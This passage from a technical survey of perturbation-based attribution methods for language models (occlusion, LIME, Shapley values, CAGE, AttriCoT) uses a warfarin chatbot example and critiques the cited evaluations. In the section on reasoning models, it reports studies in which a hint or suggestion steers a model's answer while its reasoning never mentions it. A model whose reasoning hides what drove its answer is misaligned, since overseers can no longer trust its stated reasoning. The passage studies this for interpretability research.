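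Another solution is to train a model to handle missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that left-to-right models lack a natural baseline for missing information and uses a diffusion language model instead. Such a model is trained to restore text in which mask tokens hide some positions, so it has processed masks throughout training.

Training a model with mask tokens addresses the out-of-distribution argument, but it requires a new kind of model and cannot explain an existing chatbot. A trained mask also has a specific meaning, which is that an unknown token belongs here. After "My grandmother is 82 and takes", the model may treat the hidden word as probably a medicine. The mask is therefore a good baseline for "she takes something, but we don't know what", but a poor one for "she takes nothing".

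### Fluent infills and the content they bring

The remaining approach is to fill the gap with natural text and accept that this text has a meaning of its own. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the altered inputs for LIME. For each pattern of kept and removed words, the language model writes one new text that leaves the kept words unchanged. The researchers object to free paraphrasing because a paraphrase changes many things at once, so the linear model cannot separate their effects on the score.

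The evaluation covered 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three tasks. It compared the attribution scores with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The comparison used ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5.

| Task | LIME | Shapley values (SHAP) | LIME-LLM | Gain over LIME |
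|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.681 | 34% |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.598 | 135% |

The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. The 135% gain is so large because LIME scored 0.255, far below chance, while LIME-LLM's 0.598 is only moderately above chance. Compared with SHAP, which also deletes words, the gains are 29%, 20% and 10%. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's results to broken text, but if broken text merely added noise, LIME would score around 0.5. Scores well below that mean LIME systematically ranked the marked words low. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 on hate speech and 0.745 on grammatical acceptability, both better than LIME-LLM. The scores also measure agreement with human annotators, which is a test of plausibility, so even a clear gain would not show that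 the explanations describe the classifiers more faithfully.

When LIME-LLM uses a language model to fill in removed words, it instructs the model to preserve the classifier's label in half of the altered texts and to push the classifier towards a different label in the other half. In that second half, the method tends to remove words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If the infilling model replaces "superb" with "dreadful" because it was instructed to make the review negative, the classifier's output will change whenever "superb" is missing. The linear model then gives "superb" a high score that partly reflects those instructions.

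The choice of infilling model also affects the results. With the same classifier and reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on sentiment using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 using GPT-4.1. Compute is a smaller concern for short texts, since a single request to the language model produces all 20 altered versions. Mihaila and colleagues did not test the method on long documents or on models that generate text.

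Even randomly chosen replacement words can carry relevant content. Basu and Chakraborty draw replacements from other examples in the same dataset and use a block list to exclude words that hint at a label. They found that the list did not cover the topic words in a news dataset, though they estimate that such words are rarely used as replacements. The need for a list shows that a word can be irrelevant to one question and informative for another.

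A fluent infill therefore measures the effect of "warfarin" only relative to the word that replaces it. That comparison is useful as long as the analyst names the replacement. It also makes it less surprising that Basu and Chakraborty found that verdicts on the same explanation changed with the operator. In the invented figures above, "warfarin" scored 0.05 against aspirin and 0.55 against vitamins. Together, but not separately, the two scores suggest that the chatbot's "No" depends on whether the grandmother takes something that raises the risk of bleeding, and much less on whether it is warfarin.

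## Treating the original answer as a fixed label

The simplest way to apply a perturbation method to a chatbot is to keep its original answer and compute how probable that text is under each altered prompt. The analyst ignores what the chatbot would write instead. The original answer serves as a fixed label, like "positive" in the film review.

The usual measure is the log-probability score, the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

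$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the original or altered prompt, and $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this score generalises the one used for a classifier. If the answer has only one token, the formula becomes $\log p(y_1 \mid x)$, the log probability of a single label. If deleting a clause lowers the probability of a one-word "No" from 0.80 to 0.40, occlusion gives the clause a score of log 0.80 − log 0.40 = 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A fall of 0.69 nats halves a probability, and a fall of 5 nats divides it by about 148.

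To compute the score, the analyst gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original answer and records the probability of each answer token. This method, called teacher forcing, takes a single pass through the model because all the tokens are already known. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses it to separate the effect of an intervention from the variability of sampled text. The analyst again has a fixed label, a real-valued score and a repeatable result, which are three of the four things that a classifier provided.

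Some tools add up the log probabilities instead of averaging them. For a given answer, this multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of the prompt's parts doesn't change. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the total to apply occlusion to long prompts. A prompt with 100 passages takes 101 passes, but reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt saves about half the work.

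### How Captum computes the score

Captum is an open-source library of methods for explaining models written in PyTorch. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its tools for generated text. The user marks the units in the prompt, can choose a replacement for each, and either supplies the answer to explain or lets the model write one. By default, the model writes up to 25 tokens without random sampling, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*. Captum then alters the prompt repeatedly and sums the log probabilities of that same answer's tokens each time.

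With occlusion or Shapley values, the library returns one score per unit for the whole answer and a table of scores for each answer token. With LIME, it returns only the scores for the whole answer.

Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, FL, that breaks off after "His personal interests include". They used Shapley values to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The last column below is the sum of the three published scores.

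| Detail in the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.59 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on golf and on hiking, but the two effects nearly cancel in the sum. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered. The model scored "hiking" with "playing golf" already in the text, so the −0.88 in the hiking column is only the city's effect on hiking as the second hobby of someone who plays golf.

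Captum can score any text, whether or not the model wrote it. In Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the model lists Dave's interests as "travel, golf, and hiking", but the tutorial first computes attributions for a different answer, "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." This is a reasonable way to study what makes a given text likely, but it does not explain why the model wrote its own answer.

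### Averaging over every possible word

Captum leaves the choice of replacement to the user. Shilpika and colleagues avoid that choice by averaging over every token in the model's vocabulary. Their score compares the probability of the fixed answer $y$ under the real prompt with its average probability when the token at position $i$ could be anything:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_v q(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\,P(y \mid x_{i\to v})}, \qquad q(v \mid x_{\setminus i}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i})\;p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i},\,v)$$

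The weight $q$ is the probability of token $v$ given the rest of the prompt. Left-to-right prediction alone would ignore the text after the gap, so the second formula uses Bayes' rule to include how likely that text is given each candidate. The model being explained can therefore supply all the probabilities.

In the warfarin prompt, suppose that only three words could follow "takes" and that the answer is just "No". All the numbers are invented.

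| Word | Probability from the text before | Relative fit with the question after | Combined weight | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0.1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| aspirin | 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| vitamins | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average probability of "No" is 0.64, so "warfarin" scores log(0.80/0.64), or about 0.23. Using only the text before the gap would have given 0.56, because vitamins would have dominated the average.

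A token's score is negative when other tokens in its place would have made the answer more likely. Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score for the token "age", the second half of "Passage", in a prompt about the Cassini space probe. When they changed the label "Passage" to "Sentence", the small Llama model gave a more coherent answer.

Computing the method's sum exactly takes a million evaluations for a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The method also removes only one token at a time, so if the tokeniser splits "warfarin" into pieces, the model may still infer the word from the remaining pieces. The experiments show that the calculation works, but they covered only seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they don't establish how reliable the scores are for a large chatbot.

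### What the fixed answer gives away

The log-probability score has a weakness that no choice of replacement can fix. Leave out the last full stop of the warfarin answer, so that it has ten tokens, and delete "and takes warfarin" from the prompt. When the model reaches "warfarin" in the answer, it no longer has a reason to expect that word, and the log probability might fall by 5 nats. When it reaches "bleeding", it has just read "Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of". "Bleeding" is still the obvious next word, so its log probability might fall by only 0.1. If the other eight tokens also fall by 0.1, the average fall is

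$$\frac{5 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.59$$

The average would be the same if the log-probability of each of the ten tokens had fallen by 0.59 nats, making every word of the answer about 45% less likely. It therefore does not show that almost the entire change came from one word.

It can also hide a change in the verdict. In the earlier figures, deleting the clause about warfarin lowered the probability of "No" from 0.80 to 0.40, a fall of 0.69 nats in log probability. Replacing the 0.1 for "No" with 0.69 raises the average only from 0.59 to 0.65, even though the change in the verdict matters most to the grandmother.

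The score for a later token measures only the prompt's direct effect on that token, with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. The small fall for "bleeding" therefore doesn't show that the warfarin clause had little to do with the warning. Without the clause, the model might never have started a sentence about bleeding.

This particular problem arises when an analyst wants to explain one part of an answer, such as a warning or a conclusion, whose wording depends on what the model wrote before it. It doesn't affect the total for the whole answer because, by the chain rule, the summed change is exactly the change in the log probability of the complete text.

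### A score for one exact wording

Suppose the analyst replaces "warfarin" in the prompt with "a blood thinner". The model might now write, "No. Ibuprofen with blood thinners raises the risk of bleeding." The advice and the reason are the same, but the original answer is now much less probable because it names a drug that the prompt no longer mentions. The score therefore indicates a large effect, even though a pharmacist would see almost no difference between the two answers.

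The score also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. If the probability of "No" falls to 0.40, the score is the same whether "Yes" now has a probability of 0.50 or 0.10. In the first case, the model would usually give the opposite advice. In the second, several cautious openings might share the remaining 0.50, and "No" could still be the most likely first word.

An analyst with access to the full probabilities can examine alternatives to the original tokens. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) run one fixed response under two prompts and compare the probabilities of many possible next tokens at each position. This can show that "Yes" has become more likely than "No", but it covers only one token at a time, because the next position still follows the original word. To find out what a whole alternative answer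 would contain, the analyst has to generate one.

### CAGE: tracing influence through earlier output

Walker and Ewetz, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address the problem of influence that passes through the answer. Their method, CAGE, can use occlusion or another attribution method for the individual scores. It works as follows:

1. For each token in the output, score the influence of every prompt token and every earlier output token.
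2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Treat the results as a graph in which arrows run from earlier tokens to later ones, and add up the influence along every path from the prompt to the part of the output that needs explaining.

If the matrix $A$ holds the normalised scores, with one row for each token, the last step has a compact formula:

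$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends because a token can influence only later tokens. To explain several output tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$ and reports the columns for the prompt tokens.

A reduced version of the warfarin example needs only two prompt words and two answer words. The normalised scores are invented.

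| Answer word | From "warfarin" in the prompt | From "ibuprofen" in the prompt | From "warfarin" in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| bleeding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

"Ibuprofen" in the prompt has twice as much direct influence on "bleeding" as "warfarin" does. CAGE also adds the influence that passes through the answer, which brings the total to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 for "warfarin" and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 for "ibuprofen".

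Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE at the sentence level with methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence. They used five underlying attribution methods and four models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion). They tested these on three datasets. In Facts, the model receives nine claims from Wikipedia and must list three of them. Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and MorehopQA contains questions that require several steps of reasoning about a text.

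CAGE's largest gains were in attribution coverage, which Walker and Ewetz measured on Math. Attribution coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and at most 134%. This measure favors methods that spread credit widely. In one of the paper's examples, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would achieve perfect coverage.

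The deletion tests are better evidence. They remove the highest-scoring sentences first and measure how quickly the original output becomes less probable. CAGE did better in every comparison, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. These tests still use the probability of a fixed output, so they don't show whether the model would have given a different answer.

CAGE's simple formula relies on two strong assumptions. Because it discards negative scores, it can't show that part of a prompt counted against the answer. "For a sore knee" might make the chatbot more willing to allow a few days of ibuprofen, but its influence on "No" would appear as zero. Normalisation also removes the difference between strong and weak dependence. The word "of" after "the risk" would barely change under any edit to the prompt, yet CAGE distributes as much credit for it as for "No".

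The other assumption is that influence is linear, so multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of the whole path. This leaves out cases where two facts matter only together, as warfarin and ibuprofen do here. The graph also contains only the original output, so it cannot represent a sentence the model would have written under a different prompt.

When Walker and Ewetz dropped the restrictions, keeping negative scores and skipping normalisation, some values exploded or changed sign repeatedly along the paths. On MorehopQA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the deletion score for sentence removal, where lower is better, worsened from 0.186 to 0.214. However, with a method that combines attention and gradients, skipping only the normalisation improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

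A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does keep the signs, so its scores can be positive or negative. It runs the model twice on the same response, first with the original prompt and then with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then works backwards through the network, dividing up the difference in log probability at each step. For example, if one quantity rises from 2 to 3 and multiplies another that rises from 4 to 6, the product rises from 8 to 18. DeltaTrace credits each quantity with 5 of the 10 by evenly splitting the part of the change that depends on both. The final scores add up to the measured difference.

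DeltaTrace had the best average among seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in deletion tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.380 for ordinary perturbation. However, it requires full access to the network. The tests also scored the reasoning and the answer as one text, so they don't show how well DeltaTrace explains the final answer alone.

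### Models that reason before they answer

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the choice of what to hold fixed matters much more. Suppose the chatbot first writes, "She takes warfarin, which thins the blood, and ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed", and then answers "No." If the analyst deletes the warfarin clause from the prompt but keeps this reasoning, the "No" remains almost certain. "Warfarin" then gets a score near zero for the answer, although the reasoning mentions the drug only because the prompt did.

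Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that influence can pass through reasoning in this way even when the text never mentions its source. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they chose a passage of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

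Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often it gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An analyst who held all the reasoning fixed would therefore miss much of the hint's effect on the answer. They picked questions and passages in which the hint had influenced the answer without being mentioned, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

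If the model writes new reasoning after each change to the prompt, the analyst can capture this influence. But the reasoning then varies from run to run, so each altered prompt needs many runs. With 100 continuations from each of 50 sentences, the analysis would require 5,000 generated texts for a single question. By contrast, scoring the original text takes one pass for each part removed.

That saving is the attraction of AttriCoT. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain a single passage of reasoning. The method deletes each part of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn and computes the average log probability of every later step. It then fits a linear model to the results to score the direct influence of each deleted part on each later step.

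In Wei and colleagues' tests on four models, the prompt's share of the influence was high at the start of the reasoning, fell, and rose again between about half and four-fifths of the way through. They suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but haven't confirmed this. Even when its share was low, the prompt could still act through the steps that the model had already written. *Tracing the Evidence* similarly argues that, for models that reason about images, methods that trace only direct influence or a limited number of steps underestimate the original input's influence.

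Holding the response fixed saves computation and can also reveal small effects that would be hard to find among responses that all differ. Im and colleagues used it to study the effect of suggesting that the author of an ethical dilemma was in the wrong. Adding the suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. In samples of 500 responses, they found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

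Comparing the two prompts on the same response showed that the suggestion changed the probabilities of individual words. In one example, reducing the suggestion's influence inside the model made "guilt" more likely and "suspicious" less likely in a description of the author's feelings. A fixed response is therefore well suited to finding where a prompt affects the wording, but the same prompt can look unimportant when its effect is measured on a final answer that follows fixed reasoning.

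### Borrowing another model's probabilities

The log-probability score is unavailable if a commercial model returns only text. An analyst can instead compare newly generated answers or use a different model to calculate the probability of the original answer.

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, take the second approach. They query the closed model once and keep its answer. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then computes the probability of that answer after each of many altered versions of the prompt. As in LIME, a weighted linear fit turns these probabilities into scores for the parts of the prompt. Each altered prompt is weighted by its similarity to the original in the open model's internal representation. RoPE-LIME reports only the size of each coefficient, so it doesn't show whether a part of the prompt made the answer more or less likely.

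The researchers compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, a version of LIME for generated text that queries the closed model again for every altered prompt. They used 50 multiple-choice questions and had labelled the five most influential words in each by hand. With GPT-4o-mini as the closed model, gSMILE had a ROC-AUC of 0.431 and RoPE-LIME had 0.563. Random scores would get 0.5.

RoPE-LIME did better on questions about longer texts, where the labels marked the sentences that support the correct answer. On texts of 9 to 11 sentences, its ROC-AUC was 0.622, compared with 0.498 for occlusion. Picov and Goru chose the best sampling settings separately for each range of text lengths and reported results on the same examples, which probably inflated RoPE-LIME's scores.

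The larger difficulty is that the scores show which parts of the prompt make the closed model's answer probable under Qwen-8B, and the closed model may have used different parts. In the warfarin case, the chatbot might have answered "No" mainly because the grandmother is 82, while Qwen might assign the same answer a high probability mainly because of the drug. RoPE-LIME would then highlight "warfarin". A human annotator would probably highlight it too, so agreement with human labels would not reveal the mistake.

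Smaller stand-ins can still be useful if someone checks them against the model they replace. Liu and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose probabilities they could read. Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave occlusion scores that correlated highly with the large model's, and using those scores to discard half of the passages preserved about 90% of the important ones. This gives some reason to trust a small Llama model as a guide to a large one when the task is answering questions from supplied documents, but much less reason to trust Qwen as a guide to GPT-4o-mini, which comes from a different model family. To test that pairing, an analyst would have to remove the highest-scoring words from the prompt and have GPT-4o-mini answer again.

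## Random variation and sensitivity to small edits when the answer is generated again

An analyst who removes "and takes warfarin" and has the chatbot answer again can see changes, such as a switch from "No" to "Yes", that they would miss if they kept the answer fixed. But the two answers come from separate runs, so the removal may not be why they differ.

Suppose that the new answer is "It depends on the dose and on her kidneys." There are three possible explanations:

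- **Removed content.** Without the warfarin clause, the model has less reason to say no.
- **Random sampling.** In the earlier figures, the model begins with "It" in 12% of runs even when it receives the full prompt.
- **Divergence after an early token.** Once the answer begins with "It", the rest of the text follows from that word.

With those figures, two runs of the same prompt begin with different words about 34% of the time. An analyst who compared single answers would often find an "effect" even without changing the prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which produces cheerful stories in some runs and sad ones in others. A cheerful story after removing "horrible" is therefore weak evidence that the removal changed the tone.

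### How many runs a small effect requires

The obvious remedy is to run each prompt many times and compare averages. Suppose the analyst gives each answer a score for its similarity to the original answer, and that scores for the same prompt vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Removing a certain word lowers the average score by 0.05. With $n$ runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

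$$\text{SE} = 0.1\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}} = 0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose occluding one word changes the mean score by 0.05, and scores for the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. To separate this effect from zero by two standard errors, the analyst needs $0.05 = 2 \times 0.1\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives $n = 32$ answers for each version of the prompt. Occluding each word of a 100-word prompt in turn produces 101 versions, counting the original, so the analyst must generate 101 × 32 = 3,232 answers. Scoring a fixed answer would take 101 passes through the model.

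The standard deviation can be higher than 0.1. For example, it is 0.14 if answers that begin with "No" score 0.95 and all others score 0.60. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation.

With 32 runs per prompt, the estimate of a true effect of 0.05 falls below the threshold in half of all experiments. Detecting that effect 80% of the time takes about 63 runs per prompt. Even if none of the 100 words had an effect, about five would pass the threshold by chance.

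The analyst can save some work by running the original prompt more often, because every comparison uses it. With 180 runs of the original and 18 of each altered prompt, the precision is about the same and the total falls to 1,980 runs.

### How a single token redirects an answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's final answer depends on individual tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question, including its reasoning. At each position in the response where another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted that token, let the model finish the response 30 times, and recorded the final answers.

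One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that point the model wrote "Mia", and the final answer changed to Mia Sara. Some of these changes occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In one maths problem, the most likely solution depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

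Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They looked for points in each answer where the likely outcome suddenly changed, and estimated the chance of completing an answer without sampling a token that would greatly change the outcome.

| Task | Answers with a sudden shift | Average chance of avoiding a major fork |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
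| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge questions, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that require several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin-flip task shows why a single answer can make the outcome look more certain than it was. None of the answers the model wrote contained a sudden shift, yet it had only a 20% chance of avoiding every token that would have led to a different outcome. The low figure for stories is less informative because each story had to end with one of two supplied endings.

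These results come from an old model and a small sample of questions, so they do not show how often current models fork. Repeating the analysis takes a lot of compute, since it used about a million tokens for each answer.

Because of forks, a small attribution score can also mean that a few answers changed completely, rather than that every answer changed slightly. If removing "for a sore knee" lowers the probability of "No" from 0.80 to 0.78, most answers stay the same, and the few that change completely lower the average similarity slightly.

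### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, so the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). In practice, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

Generating an answer again can produce different text partly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models often use BF16, a much coarser 16-bit format that has no value between 20 and 20.125. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

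*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation in answers to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Rounding can then produce a different result, whereas a processor that repeats the same calculation in the same order normally gets the same result. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

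*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that batching can change a model's answer to a fixed prompt. When Qwen3-8B received one prompt in a batch of 8 copies, its answer first differed from the answer to a single request at token 58. The answers in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 requests, were identical to the single-request answer. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

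*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much results varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% with BF16 but hardly varied with 32-bit numbers. Another fix is to always add numbers in the same order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical outputs this way even when batches change. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't apply either fix.

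Greedy answers would be a poor basis for attribution even if they were perfectly repeatable, because greedy decoding turns gradual changes in probability into all-or-nothing changes in the answer. Suppose that removing the warfarin clause lowers the probability of "No" from 0.80 to 0.41 and raises that of "It" to 0.40. The answer still begins with "No", so the clause appears to have no effect on the verdict. If a trivial further edit then lowers "No" to 0.39, the answer changes, and the explanation attributes the whole change to that edit. Users of most applications also rarely see greedy answers.

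Other decoding settings also affect attribution scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varied temperature, top-p and two further settings, and reports that HETA's scores changed by less than 1%, while scores from methods based on ablation, gradients or similarity varied markedly. HETA's own developers made this comparison, but the direction of the result is plausible because HETA measures shifts in the model's probabilities rather than differences between sampled texts.

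### Edits that leave the meaning alone

Running each prompt many times reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove the effect of wording. Removing any part of a prompt also changes its length, rhythm and grammar, and a model may respond to those changes. Yang and colleagues cite Webson and Pavlick (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023) as earlier evidence that models are sensitive to arbitrary differences in phrasing.

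Models from 2026 still show this sensitivity when they assign labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate how exposed work tasks are to automation. A second model rewrote the instructions three times, changing the wording, sentence structure and order of sections but keeping every definition and threshold. On 1,000 tasks, the new "exposed" or "not exposed" labels matched the originals for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. Most changes were small, and 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original rating. Some changes may have come from sampling, because repeating the original instructions could also change labels.

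*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability when it tested four models on dilemmas such as whether to attend first to a watercolour painting or a dog left out in the rain. Across 262 prompts, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. Two judges had screened the paraphrases, probably removing those most likely to change the meaning. The result is also an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An attribution score for a single prompt requires the answers to that prompt to be stable, which is a stricter condition.

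Repeated runs of a prompt can give stable answers even when a small edit to the prompt would change them. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected 20 genes from the same table of results using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two lists had few genes in common, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have responded to a real difference in the instructions. But an analyst who only repeated one of the prompts would have concluded that there was almost no noise.

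Small changes to a story can have large effects. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model write about a sea captain named Lyra. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, kept the random numbers the same, and had the model generate the rest again. The new story matched the old one for a while, then diverged. Lyra ended up alone and regretful, whereas Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship also changed the story.

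Yang and colleagues propose to measure this background sensitivity and compare every edit with it. For each targeted edit, they have a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share of its tokens. They then calculate

$$\Delta = d(p, p') - d(p, p'')$$

where $d$ measures how much the output changes, $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ the prompt with the targeted edit, and $p''$ the paraphrase. A statistical test over many prompts shows whether $\Delta$ is above zero on average.

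They used this approach to re-examine a study that had found medical models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The approach still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it does not erase every effect. The choice of $d$ also matters. For example, comparing probabilities detects a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 that counting changed answers misses.

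The same idea could work for a single free-form answer. Suppose that deleting "and takes warfarin" lowers the average similarity by 0.20, and that harmless paraphrases of the same size lower it by 0.12 on average. That leaves only 0.08 to attribute to the missing fact. If individual paraphrases lower it by between 0.02 and 0.25, a drop of 0.20 is not unusual. A paraphrase is still an imperfect control, because it leaves a complete sentence and a deletion may not.

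### What llmSHAP guarantees about Shapley values

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot and colleagues analyse how sampling affects the rules that make Shapley values attractive. Their method removes parts of a prompt, has the model answer again, and scores each new answer by how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt.

In a reduced warfarin prompt, the units are "is 82" and "takes warfarin". Suppose that many runs would give these average similarities:

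| Units kept | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| "is 82" | 0.70 |
| "takes warfarin" | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Writing $a$ for the age and $w$ for the drug, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(a)-v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(aw)-v(w)\big]$$

$$\phi_w = \tfrac12\big[v(w)-v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(aw)-v(a)\big]$$

The two values add up to the total change of 0.40 because the intermediate scores cancel, as in the film review. This property, called efficiency, can fail when each formula uses a separate run to compute $v(a)$ and the runs give different scores.

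Naudot and colleagues therefore consider caching, which means running each version of the prompt once and reusing the result. The next table shows what happens if the run with only "is 82" returns 0.90 instead of its average of 0.70. All other scores equal their averages.

| Score used for "is 82" alone | "is 82" | "takes warfarin" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
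| Fresh runs, 0.90 and then 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One cached run, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Caching restores the correct sum but reverses the ranking of the two units. The unlucky run adds 0.10 to one unit's score and subtracts 0.10 from the other's, so the error can't be seen in the total. With fresh runs, the total is wrong, which at least shows that something varied. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching may make the model look less random than it is in use.

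Under the null-player rule, a unit that never changes the score must receive zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that their method satisfies this rule even with fresh runs, but the proof assumes that the *observed* scores with and without the unit are equal for every combination of the other units. They describe the property as "if observed, then guaranteed".

A unit is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero only if adding it never changes the similarity score, which almost never holds when answers are random. Suppose that "please" has no influence on the model's probabilities. The analyst still compares one sampled answer with another, so the scores with and without "please" will usually differ. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Shapley value of "please" has a standard deviation of 0.1 in a prompt with two units and about 0.02 in a prompt with ten. Caching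 doesn't help, because the versions with and without "please" are different prompts and each has its own stored answer. For the same reason, two units with equal roles will usually get different Shapley values.

Repeated sampling reduces all of these errors. Averaging 25 runs of each version cuts the standard deviation to a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.02 for "please" in the two-unit prompt. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging does not restore efficiency if the analyst draws new runs each time a version appears in the formula. The analyst can avoid this by storing and reusing the average for each version. The values then sum exactly to the difference between the stored averages, and the spread of the 25 runs shows how uncertain each value is. This requires 25 times as many answers as caching a single run of each version.

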